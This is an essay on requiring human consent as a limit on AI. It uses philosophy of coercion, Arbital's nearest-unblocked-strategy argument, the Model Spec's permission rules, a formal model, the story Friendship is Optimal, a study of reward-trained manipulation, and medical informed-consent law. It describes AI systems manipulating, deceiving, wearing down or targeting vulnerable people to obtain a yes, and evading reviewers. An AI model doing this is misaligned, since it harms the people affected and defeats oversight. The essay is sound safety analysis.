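# Requiring human consent as a limit on AI, and how consent can be extracted or manufactured

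## What a consent requirement is and what it is meant to prevent

A consent requirement for AI is a rule that a system may do a given thing to or for a person only after that person has agreed. Familiar software already follows small versions of this rule, as when a coding assistant asks before deleting files or a travel-booking assistant asks before spending money. The rule could in principle also bind a system far more capable than the people it deals with. The larger aim in that case is to prevent the system from doing things to people against their will, even things it calculates to be good for them.

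The idea of requiring consent comes from ethics and law, where a person's consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon who cuts into an unwilling patient commits an assault, but may make the same cut if the patient has agreed to the operation. Philosophers therefore treat consent as a power that people hold over what others may do to them.

Consent makes an act permissible only if the agreement came about in the right way, which a signature given at gunpoint did not. Recorded consent is an observable sign of agreement, such as a click, a signature or a spoken yes. Valid consent is agreement that makes the act permissible because the person was competent, informed and free enough when they gave it. A computer can log a click, but whether the click amounts to valid consent depends on facts about the person and how the question reached them, which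 the log may not contain.

### What counts as coercion

The most obvious way to get invalid consent is to coerce someone. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body by force, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. Threats are the harder case for a consent rule because they get the person to say yes, which physical force doesn't require. Below, "coercion" means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse than they would otherwise be or are entitled to be.

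The "or" in that definition leaves open a question that philosophers have long disputed. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than they would be in some comparison situation, and an offer proposes to make them better off. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern discussion, called that situation the baseline. It can be the normal course of events or the course of events that morality requires. Both baselines make a robber's demand a threat, since people are not normally shot for keeping their wallets and morality forbids shooting them for it. The baselines give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever course of events the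 recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Kiener reports that critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

Alan Wertheimer built morality into the definition more openly. On his "two-pronged" theory, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and the victim is morally entitled to give in. If a thug threatens to cut off your arm unless you damage a car, he coerces you, because you may damage a car to save your arm. If he threatens to trample your flowers unless you kill someone, then on this theory he does not coerce you into killing, because you may not kill to save your flowers. According to *Notes to Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer also accepted several baselines, with the choice depending on what is at issue in the claim.

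This is a problem for anyone who wants to write "never coerce" into a machine, because the instruction needs a baseline. If the designers choose the normal course of events, a system that controls much of a person's daily life could, like the slave owner, establish a bad routine and then offer relief from it without violating the instruction. The moral baseline rules this out, but it requires an account of what everyone is entitled to, and nobody has a complete one.

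### The nearest unblocked strategy

Gaps like these might not matter much if the system had no reason to look for them. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), explains why some systems would end up using them without malice.

Suppose a system scores every plan it can conceive with a utility function, a numerical measure of how well the plan serves its goal, and picks the plan with the highest score. The programmers dislike the winning plan, so they add a penalty for every plan in the category they think it belongs to. Whatever made that plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too, so the new winner is apt to be a similar plan that falls just outside the penalised category. For example, forcing a drug on people might score 90, paying them to take it 85, and helping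 them with their shopping 10. A penalty of 100 on force lowers the first plan's score to −10, so the system switches to paying people, which still scores far higher than helping with their shopping.

Arbital predicts this pattern when three conditions hold. First, the system must search for plans by their consequences, or by some other criterion that a neighbouring plan can also meet. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can check all the neighbouring plans. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because no square behaves almost like the centre while failing the definition of the centre. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess programmers can define exactly which final positions count as a win, so they don't need an endless series of patches to specify good play, but no one can define a good human life that exactly.

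The entry's main example starts with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it can consider a wider range of plans, and it starts planning to administer heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for administering heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise the other prohibited drugs one by one, and it considers researching a drug that is on no list. After some effort they find a category that covers the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs and, once they have penalised using machines, to pay humans to do it.

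So the programmers penalise all non-voluntary administration of happiness-producing drugs, whoever carries it out. The system then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to use heroin voluntarily. The programmers add a penalty for AIs that persuade humans to take drugs, and the system goes back to the garbage. Everything looks fine until the system becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will. It then finds the option of altering human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

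The argument is a thought experiment. Arbital offers only modest observational evidence for it, which is that when a law closes off a profitable practice, businesses and other economic actors very often turn to something similar that just escapes the letter of the law. Arbital also acknowledges that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. In the comments, a reader argues that people are unlikely to build a system designed to "maximise this, minus some ad hoc exceptions", because anyone sensible can see that the design is doomed. The entry's author replies that the designs this reader prefers, agents guided by human approval, would probably also turn out to maximise something over a rich domain once someone worked out the architecture. The disagreement is unresolved, and it matters because the argument applies fully to systems that search hard for whatever achieves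 a goal and much less to other systems.

For a system that does search in that way, a ban on coercion is one more penalty term, and it leaves many other ways to get consent. One is inducement. Kiener describes a case from Joel Feinberg in which a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child if, and only if, she sleeps with him. He threatens nothing and did not cause her poverty. Feinberg calls the offer coercive, but many theorists hold that only threats coerce, and a rule based on their view would allow it. The system could also use deception, since a person who acts on a false belief need not have faced any threat. Or it could use pressure that stops short of a threat, such as the expectations placed on someone whose relative needs a kidney. Philosophers disagree over whether that is coercion. The designers could extend the ban to each of these in turn,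 but that would mean writing patches again.

### Why asking first looks like a better rule

Under a consent requirement, an AI system may not take a given kind of action until the affected person says yes, whereas a ban permits everything that nobody thought to forbid. Arbital recommends a rule with the same structure, in which AI systems may use only strategies that people have actively approved (a whitelist), rather than any plan that isn't on a list of bad ones.

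In the happiness example, the single rule "do not act on a person who has not agreed" blocks the heroin, the cocaine and the drug that was on no list. It also blocks acts done through machines and hired helpers, if it is written to cover them, and the final step of altering people's brains, which no programmer foresaw. The rule needs no definition of a good life because it leaves the judgment to the person affected, who has a stake in the answer and knows their own circumstances. Two people can answer differently and both get what they want, and the same person can accept a drug in hospital and refuse it at home.

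The advertising campaign, however, meets the consent requirement. People take the heroin because they have agreed to, even though the system that planned for them to take it also brought about their agreement. An ordinary whitelist avoids this problem to the extent that people write it without the system's help. With a consent requirement, the entries come from people the system approaches, and it may control much of the solicitation, meaning how consent is requested: the wording, the timing, the order and repetition of requests, the options shown and the choice of whom to ask. If consent would permit a plan that scores well, the system's search can extend to ways of getting that consent.

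### The forms the rule takes

The most common consent requirement in AI today is the permission prompt, in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as running code or sending email) stops to ask its user to approve a step. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT and the company's other products should behave, gives several examples. When a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London, it lists the proposed flights, hotel nights and transfers, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks whether to go ahead. When asked to clean up an inbox, it offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. In a third example, the user has turned on "auto-apply code", and the assistant edits the program without asking again because the setting counts as consent to every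 edit within the task.

These examples rest on a rule at the document's highest level of authority, which neither developers nor users can override. The assistant must act within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. It also includes a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope, and it binds any other agents to which the assistant hands work. The assistant needs new approval to go beyond the scope, even when the extra step seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI does not want the assistant to ask about everything, though, because constant trivial confirmations "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

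A separate section on influence prohibits the assistant from ever steering the user in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. The document also rules out revenue as a goal. For example, a user on the free plan who is short of money and wonders about upgrading should get a fair comparison, not a sales pitch. Together these provisions limit what an assistant may do without consent and some of the ways it may seek consent.

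These rules still fall short of a general consent requirement. The agreement is between the assistant and its user, but the person affected may be somebody else, such as the recipient of an email the assistant sends. The Model Spec gives such people some protection. By default, the assistant should not mislead them, should consider their plausible goals and preferences when interpreting instructions, and should favour approaches that disrupt them as little as possible, but it does not have to get their agreement first. Agreement can also be tacit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares the assistant to a consultant working under a client's scope of work, authorised by "explicit or implicit agreement". OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes mostly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about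 what the model can do. They do not mention the rules on autonomy or steering, although both notices refer to other small edits.

How far the models obey the Model Spec is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and says that current models do not yet fully meet it. OpenAI's published compliance tests cover text-only interactions, and it measures behaviour in agentic settings internally. Outsiders therefore cannot use the published tests to see how often its agents overstep their scope.

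Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Claude's constitution* that it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls that document the final authority on how Claude should behave. The constitution does allow that firm rules make sense when errors would be severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate. All three conditions apply to consent. If a system may judge for itself when asking is unnecessary, a user can try to argue it out of asking, and it might also convince itself that the person would surely have said yes.

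The most ambitious form would be a hard constraint that stops a much more powerful AI from doing anything to anyone who has not agreed, whatever else it pursues. Arbital describes something close to this in a parenthetical remark, which allows that the happiness story might end without disaster if the AI kept checking new policies with its users indefinitely. But the entry adds other conditions, including that the AI does not deceive its programmers, does not hide its real aims and lets them edit its goals, and it advises against relying on the arrangement at all. I would take those conditions seriously, since checking with users gives little protection if the system can mislead them about what it is checking. The AI in that story also consults only its users, a much smaller group than everyone its plans might affect.

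### Extracted and manufactured consent

A system that needs a person's consent, and can influence whether they give it, can go wrong in two ways. It can extract consent by wearing the person down or cornering them, without changing what they want. It can also manufacture consent by creating beliefs or wishes in the person so that they will agree.

Suppose an assistant needs access to a user's private messages to complete its task, and she would rather not give it. If it asks at every login until she clicks "allow" to stop the requests, it has extracted her consent, but she still doesn't want it to read her messages. If it instead convinces her, falsely, that someone has broken into her account and that only a full scan will help, she clicks "allow" willingly. The record is the same in both cases. Someone else could tell them apart by asking her again when she is under no pressure. If she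 had been worn down, she would probably take her permission back. If she had been deceived, she would keep giving it until someone corrected the false belief.

The second definition has to be applied carefully, because honest explanation also produces beliefs. A doctor who tells a patient what a scan found may hope the patient will agree to surgery, but the patient's consent is still sound if the doctor presented the truth fairly. Consent is defective when it comes from deception or from manipulation, which is influence that is neither force nor fair argument, such as exploiting a bias, an emotion or a false impression. The invented break-in is clearly not fair argument. The heroin campaign is much harder to classify, because it might contain no false statement and still leave people with a wish they never had before.

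A consent requirement may close the gaps that a ban on coercion leaves open, or it may shift the pressure from the act itself to how the system obtains consent.

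## How a consent rule moves pressure from the act to the asking

A few symbols help to show when the pressure would shift. Suppose an AI system chooses an act *a*, which it will carry out if the person agrees, and a solicitation *s*, which is its way of asking. Let v(a) be the amount the act adds to the system's score, Y(a,s) the probability that the person says yes to that act under that solicitation, and c(s) the cost of asking in that way, in time, money or lost goodwill. Suppose also that the consent rule requires only a recorded yes, and that a refusal earns the system nothing. A system that searches for the highest expected score will then choose the act and the solicitation that together maximise

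v(a) · Y(a,s) − c(s)

The formula has no term for how good the act is for the person. The person's interests affect it only through Y, because people tend to refuse things that look bad for them. If the system can raise Y only by choosing a better act, the rule pushes it towards acts that people accept. But it may not choose a better act if it can also raise Y by asking more effectively.

Suppose a system has two plans, and for now assume that asking for consent doesn't lower the system's score. Plan A is worth 4 to the system and 90% of people accept it, so its expected score is 3.6. Plan B is worth 10, but only 20% of people accept it when asked neutrally, so it scores 2.0. If the system can't change the wording, it picks plan A. The designers hoped for this result, since without a consent rule the system would have carried out plan B on everyone. Now suppose the system writes the request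 itself, and its best version gets 60% of people to accept plan B. Plan B then scores 6.0, and the system switches to it. It could rewrite the request for plan A too, but plan A would score only 4 even if everyone accepted.

The system switches from plan A to plan B once more than 36% of people accept plan B, far below 60%. Each extra percentage point of acceptance is worth 0.1 for plan B and 0.04 for plan A, so the system gains most by working on its requests for whatever it values most, whether or not people like the idea.

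Plan B is ahead by 2.4, so the system would go back to plan A if the persuasive request carried an expected penalty of more than 2.4. A fine for manipulative requests could provide that penalty. With a fine of 20 and a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is 2.0 and the system still chooses plan B. Once the chance passes 12%, it chooses plan A. But a fine that depends on detection also rewards the system for finding requests that inspectors don't recognise as manipulative.

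If everyone who would accept the neutral request also accepts the persuasive one, then 40 of every 60 people who agree to plan B do so only because of how the system asked. Their consent may still be valid if the system's version simply explained the plan better. But the formula doesn't distinguish a clear explanation from a misleading one, so the system will use whichever gets more people to agree.

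*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers some evidence that approval can depend on how information is presented. The study compared a display organised around the consequence of an AI agent's next action with a log containing matching evidence. Reviewers who used the display approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster, although the sample was too small to settle the difference in approval rates. The display was designed to help people notice danger, so a system scored on the approvals it gets would have a reason to show them the log instead.

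### Who chooses the wording

In the example, fixing the wording was enough to bring the system back to plan A, but this is harder than it sounds because someone still has to choose the wording. An online thought experiment, *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, describes an AI called Albert that is preparing a presentation for its programmers. One version is transparent, while another uses phrases that recall horror films Albert knows they have seen and exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth. Albert predicts that the second version will get the programmers to do what Albert wants.

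One reader replies that Albert should show neither version, because its designers should have made it submit any high-impact calculation to humans automatically. Albert would then have less control over the request. But if a system can predict how people will respond to each wording, then choosing a wording still means, in effect, choosing an answer, even if it picks the transparent one. Designers could ask it to ignore the predicted answer and pick whatever wording informs people best, but an observer who sees only the finished request may be unable to tell whether it did.

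### When a no is only temporary

Many systems can also ask more than once. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of agreeing to each request, independent of the others, and one yes is enough. The chance of getting a yes within n requests is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 requests and reaches about 79% at 30.

This happens because the system can keep asking after a refusal, while a single yes gives it permission for good. If the first refusal were also final, the chance would stay at 5%. Instead, refusing 29 times doesn't protect the person on the thirtieth request. If the person can withdraw the yes later, some of the damage can be undone, but withdrawing it doesn't help once the system has deleted the photographs or sent the money.

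A refusal also gives the system no reason to stop. If the act is worth 10 and each request has a 5% chance of success, a request is worth 0.5 on average. The system gains by asking if making the request uses up less than that. A refusal doesn't change these numbers, so the system asks again.

The 79% figure depends heavily on the assumption that answers are independent, so that a person who has already refused is as likely to agree as one being asked for the first time. If 5% of people would agree whenever the system asked and the rest never would, the first request would still succeed 5% of the time, but thirty requests would do no better. If half of all people would always refuse and the other half had a 10% chance of agreeing each time, the first request would again succeed 5% of the time, and thirty requests would produce at least one agreement about 48% of the time. Repetition therefore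 achieves more when people answer from the hurry or mood of the moment than when they answer from settled views.

Assuming independence also ignores how the requests affect people. Repeated requests may tire someone into agreeing, or annoy them so much that they refuse on principle or stop using the product. A capable system would also vary its thirty requests, since it could learn from each refusal and try a different wording or time of day.

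### Requiring a valid yes

Designers could repair the rule by requiring a valid yes instead of a recorded one. In the model, they would replace Y(a,s) with the probability that the person gives a yes and that the yes is valid. A program cannot look up whether a yes is valid, so the designers have to write a test for it. They might require that the request contain no false statements, that the person see a list of risks, and that an hour pass before the person answers. The system will then maximise v(a) times the probability of a yes that passes the test. If some invalid yeses can pass, the system can still select requests that produce them.

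Suppose the request that got 60% of people to accept plan B contained a lie, and the test now forbids lies. The system's best remaining request mentions only the attractive facts and gets 45% acceptance. Plan B now scores 4.5, which still beats plan A's 3.6. The ban has protected a quarter of the people who would have agreed, but the system still chooses plan B. If the designers then forbid omissions, the next request may rely on timing or on the order of the options. This is the nearest unblocked strategy again, with ways of asking in place of drugs. The system returns to plan A only when every request that passes the test gets less than 36% acceptance.

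Arbital explains why people might underestimate how hard such a test is to write. The set of molecules that are safe to eat has a very complicated boundary, but people think of it as a single scale from poisonous to harmless, so the instruction "nothing poisonous" feels simple. The word "valid" may be deceptive in the same way. People can often recognise an unfair request but may still be unable to write down in advance what all unfair requests have in common.

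Designers could instead have a reviewer judge each request, which might catch tricks that nobody had listed. But if the system drafts thousands of requests and sends the one it predicts is most likely to get consent, the reviewer may need to predict people's responses about as well as the system does to see why that one works.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which generated fleet designs for a naval wargame in the early 1980s, found new loopholes after people changed the rules. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, quotes an account of this. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's method led to the use of warships as tenders, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation.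 For 1982 the organisers made the swap slower. According to the account, their changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. The organisers had a written rulebook to work from, but nobody has one that covers all the ways of asking a person for something.

### Can an AI learn the rule behind the patches?

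Armstrong's post describes a cleaning robot that keeps breaking vases. Its programmers forbid it to break vases of one colour after another, until they reach black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggests avoiding this endless patching by having the robot treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases.

He then tries a harder list, asking whether an AI could infer that it mustn't imprison small children from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk". The patch about drunkenness is already close to a rule about valid consent. Designers could add patches against inventing an emergency or asking somebody thirty times, and hope the AI would infer that it also shouldn't bury a fee in the small print.

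Armstrong leaves open whether this can work and raises the possibility that the AI will simply learn "Manipulate the human". This is a danger with consent because the patches come from people who objected to something, and a system can avoid further objections either by behaving better or by making sure people don't object.

His readers disagree about how likely the bad lesson is. One argues that neural networks trained to recognise images generalise well, apparently because they learn simple patterns more readily than lists of exceptions. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours, so the network should tend to learn the rule its programmers meant. Another replies that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If humans reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" will often be the simplest rule that fits the data.

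The second reader's point is especially important for consent, because "get a yes" is much simpler than "get a yes from someone competent, informed and free enough". Designers could train the system on cases where it got a yes but they marked the result as bad, which would rule out plain "get a yes". But "get a yes that the reviewers will accept" would still fit every case, including those where the reviewers were fooled.

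A third reader offers some reassurance about a related worry, that an AI might change its own concept of human happiness to one that is easier to satisfy. An AI confident that its job was to increase human happiness would judge that change by its current concept and see that the change made nobody happier. Similarly, a system that had really learned to seek valid consent would reject a new trick for getting an invalid yes, so a great deal depends on what it learns first.

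A system can understand what its designers meant by consent and still not pursue it, if its training or its score rewards the recorded yes. A salesman can similarly understand why a customer's signature is unfair and still collect the commission. The problem therefore remains even if the vase example is unrealistic, as some readers may object. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the others, and an AI of human ability would probably understand the instruction equally well.

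Armstrong later wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't say there which parts he had given up. He has continued to work on the underlying problem. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AXRP podcast, covers his attempts to get an AI to extend a concept sensibly when circumstances change, for example to decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog. Consent would be a hard test for any such method, because the system extending the concept also benefits from extending it too far.

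### A consent rule obeyed to the letter

*Friendship is Optimal*, a story Iceman published online in 2012, is about an AI that follows a consent rule and still gets nearly everything it is after. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, a games company builds the AI, CelestAI, to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Its goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI discovers how to upload human minds into the game permanently, which destroys the person's body, and it may upload only people who consent.

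The rule requires spoken or written consent, but the person doesn't have to be informed or of sound mind. CelestAI exploits this and tailors its approach to each person. With David, a lonely student, it dwells on his lack of success with women. Lars, who cares about money and status, gets drunk on a single virtual beer before he agrees, and the story suggests that CelestAI put extra alcohol into his blood. When Lars objects that its methods amount to coercion, CelestAI answers that they don't meet the definition its programmers gave it. It seldom lies outright, relying instead on omissions and careful wording.

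CelestAI also exploits the fact that a yes is final, while a refusal doesn't stop it from asking again. A companion TV Tropes page, *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, points out that CelestAI will go on asking however often a person refuses, and that any agreement counts, even one given in anger or frustration. People who don't want to upload have to avoid agreeing even once for the rest of their lives.

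CelestAI also needs consent to alter an uploaded mind. After Lars uploads, he spends an unhappy month as a pony. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it, and asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would want the change. It stares at him until he realises that it did. He would have refused at the start, so it let the month go badly and waited for him to ask. CelestAI got its yes by controlling his circumstances, with hardly any asking. To cover such cases, the model would need a third term in Y for the person's situation when the question comes.

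The essayist Gwern reports in *MLP: Immanetizing The Equestrian* that readers split about evenly between seeing the outcome as a utopia and seeing it as a horrifying dystopia. Gwern's example of a typical reaction is that the story's world would be hell but better than ours. But a person could think the uploaded life is wonderful and still hold that Lars never validly agreed to it.

The story is not evidence about real systems. Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety, and he could give CelestAI whatever abilities the plot needed. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he argues that AI has turned out very differently. He writes that models like GPT predict the next word based on their training data, and have no machinery that generates plans and compares how well they serve a goal.

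### Three conditions for the shift

Pressure can move from the act to the asking whenever the AI gains from a yes, the AI can shape the request, and whoever enforces the rule checks only the record. Iceman's objection is a good one against the idea of an AI that consciously plots to get a signature, but the shift doesn't require conscious plotting. Training may select for effective requests long before the system meets the person it will ask.

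In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found a similar effect with approval in place of consent. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and used approval from simulated users (something like a thumbs up) as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. All three conditions held: the models gained from approval, wrote the messages that came before it, and were rewarded on the feedback alone.

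The models also learned to identify and target users who were vulnerable to manipulation, even when these made up only 2% of the simulated users. They behaved appropriately with everyone else, which makes the manipulation hard to find. An inspector who read conversations with 20 randomly chosen users would have about a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The experiment is limited evidence about consent, because the users were simulated and a thumbs up doesn't give the model permission to do anything. But it shows that a model can learn targeted manipulation from the reward alone, without anyone programming it to compare plans.

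The conditions are matters of degree, and weakening any of them means less pressure moves from the act to the asking. A system has no incentive to influence the answer if it scores the same whether the person agrees or refuses, and it has few ways to do so if it can't choose the wording, the timing or the person, and can't ask again. If inspectors also check how consent was obtained, some requests no longer benefit the system, but the designers then have to write a test for that check.

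Commercial products don't yet do much about the third condition. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial AI agents. The commercial agents often enforce permissions with prompts, which are laborious for the user and tend to register only a click. Their only alternative to constant prompts tends to be guardrails in which another AI judges what the agent may do, and users can't always control these. The survey criticises such enforcement for low transparency and accountability, which makes the AI's judgments hard for users to inspect.

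### What the rule achieves even so

A consent rule that checks only the record still protects people better than no rule. In the example, a system with no rule carries out plan B on all 100 people. Under the rule, even with full control of the wording, it gets 60 to agree and must leave the other 40 alone, at least until it asks again. It can't simply use force, and it has to put effort into persuasion that may fail.

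The veto is also stronger than a penalty. A system that loses 100 points for using force will still use it if the plan is worth 200. Under a consent rule, the plan's value is multiplied by the chance of consent, so a plan that everyone is certain to refuse scores zero, however valuable it is. The protection is much weaker when refusal is only likely. If a plan is worth 1,000 to the system, a 1% chance of consent makes it worth 10, which is more than plan B scores at its best.

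A consent rule also creates records that investigators would not have if the AI never had to ask. These records help even when each entry shows little more than a click. If 60% of people accept the system's own request but only 20% accept a neutrally worded one in a trial, an investigator has good reason to look at what the system told people. A log that includes earlier refusals would also show how many times the system asked.

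In *Friendship is Optimal*, the last man on Earth refuses to upload, and CelestAI fails to persuade him but never forces him. His veto covers only his own mind and body, though, and soon after he dies CelestAI begins to turn the planet into computers.

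## What medicine requires for a valid yes

Designers who want an AI to get a valid yes, and not just a recorded one, can borrow from medicine. Doctors and medical researchers usually know far more than the people they ask, and they often want the answer to be yes, so courts, regulators and philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a patient's agreement valid.

### How the doctrine grew

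In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judgment set out ten principles for research on human beings, now called *The Nuremberg Code*. The Code opens by making the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, must know and understand enough to make an informed decision, and must be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, so a signature obtained by deceit doesn't count as consent.

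The Code dealt with experiments. For ordinary treatment, American courts had mainly asked whether the patient agreed to the procedure at all. That began to change with the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). Martin Salgo's doctors had injected dye into his aorta to take X-rays, and his legs were paralysed afterwards. They admitted they hadn't explained the procedure's details or possible dangers. The court held that a doctor must not withhold facts a patient needs for an "intelligent consent", or play down known dangers to get the patient to agree. LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent* quotes the traditional view that no earlier court had suggested doctors might be liable for failing to disclose more than the nature of the procedure. But the court also gave doctors some discretion in discussing risks, since a frightened patient might refuse an operation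 that carried hardly any danger.

That discretion was at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, had severe pain between his shoulder blades, and a neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours the lower half of his body was paralysed. Spence testified that about 1% of such operations could lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might put them off surgery they needed and cause psychological reactions that made the surgery less likely to succeed.

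The trial judge had ended the case in Spence's favour, but the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial. Most American courts at the time asked whether doctors customarily disclosed the risk in question. The D.C. Circuit objected that this let doctors alone decide what to reveal, and that a real custom might not exist. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant.

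The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, divided the consent process for research into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It made researchers responsible for checking that people had understood, if necessary by testing them.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and small, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, believing women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court required doctors to disclose anything a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and anything the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient.

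Spence and Montgomery's obstetrician both kept quiet partly because they expected the truth to change the patient's answer. Under the patient-centred test, that expectation is a strong reason to speak. Likewise, if an AI predicts that mentioning a fact would make people less likely to agree to its request, it probably ought to disclose that fact.

### Two meanings of informed consent

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter in Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), separates two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, which is one account of valid consent. The patient substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free from other people's control, and intentionally gives a professional permission to carry it out. The second is effective consent, which is consent obtained through whatever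 procedure the law or the institution requires. This is closer to recorded consent that has passed the official checks.

Autonomous authorisation and effective consent can each exist without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine 19-year-old twins, Carol and Martie. Martie, who was born with one kidney, urgently needs a transplant after the twins are in a car accident. Carol has thought for years about what she would do in this situation, and she agrees to donate after discussing it in detail with the surgeons and her friends. But their parents sue, and because the legal age for consenting to surgery in their state is 21, Carol's consent is not effective even though she authorised the operation autonomously.

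Lax legal rules can accept consent that was not informed. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even when the patient did not. If the doctor gave no information, the consent still counts if a reasonable person would have agreed after hearing it. An AI following such a rule could skip the explanation whenever it was confident that a reasonable person would agree.

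A machine can check effective consent directly by confirming that the person is over 18, that the required text appeared on the screen, that a day has passed and that the person then clicked "agree". It can only estimate whether the person understood the text or felt free to refuse, based on their questions, hesitation or quiz answers. Hospitals have the same difficulty, and Faden and Beauchamp note that rules about a professional's behaviour are easier for institutions to monitor and enforce.

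They still think autonomous authorisation should be the standard for judging the official rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, wrongly rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer yeses that are not autonomous. They don't claim any particular percentage is good enough, and they accept that the burdens on doctors, researchers and patients also matter.

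A checklist for valid consent can let through more invalid yeses when the asker adapts to it. Suppose that out of 100 yeses, 80 are valid and 20 are not, and that a checklist passes 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. It then passes 72 valid yeses and 2 invalid ones, so fewer than 3% of those it passes are invalid. If the asker learns to shape its requests so that 60% of the invalid yeses pass, 12 get through and the share rises to about 14%. A hospital's record with ordinary doctors is therefore weak evidence of how its checklist would perform with an AI that searches for ways to pass.

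### Who is able to consent

Competence means the ability to perform a task, so Faden and Beauchamp argue that nobody can judge it without specifying the task. A patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, dangerous one. Someone who cannot decide about treatment during an acute manic phase may be able to a month later. The ability also comes in degrees, although an institution has to set a threshold and treat everyone above it as competent.

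In practice, a patient's competence determines whom doctors ask for consent. If the patient is found incompetent, somebody else has to authorise the treatment, or the institution has to use another procedure. An asker who expects the patient to refuse could therefore gain from a finding of incompetence, particularly if a more agreeable relative would then decide. An AI that screens people for competence before asking for their consent has the same incentive if it benefits from getting consent.

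The person asking for consent can also lower the other person's competence to give it. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) describes a physician who gives an anxious patient a sedative that also makes people think less clearly and worry less about risks. Because of these effects, the patient agrees to an operation. Dougherty counts this consent as invalid because someone who asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to decide. If the yes results from breaking that duty, the person who asked cannot use it to justify the act.

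### What the asker has to tell

The courts in *Canterbury* disagreed over whether disclosure should follow custom or the patient's needs. That choice leads to three possible standards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* calls the professional, reasonable person, and individual standards. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what members of the profession conventionally mention. The individual standard requires them to disclose whatever the particular patient would find relevant given their own values, even if unusual.

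A professional standard for AI would let companies' usual practice define what they have to tell users. The individual standard seems better suited to a system that knows its user well, since such a system could tell a pianist about a small risk to the fingers that most people would ignore. But much the same knowledge would help the system work out which facts she would rather not hear and how to word them so that she agrees anyway.

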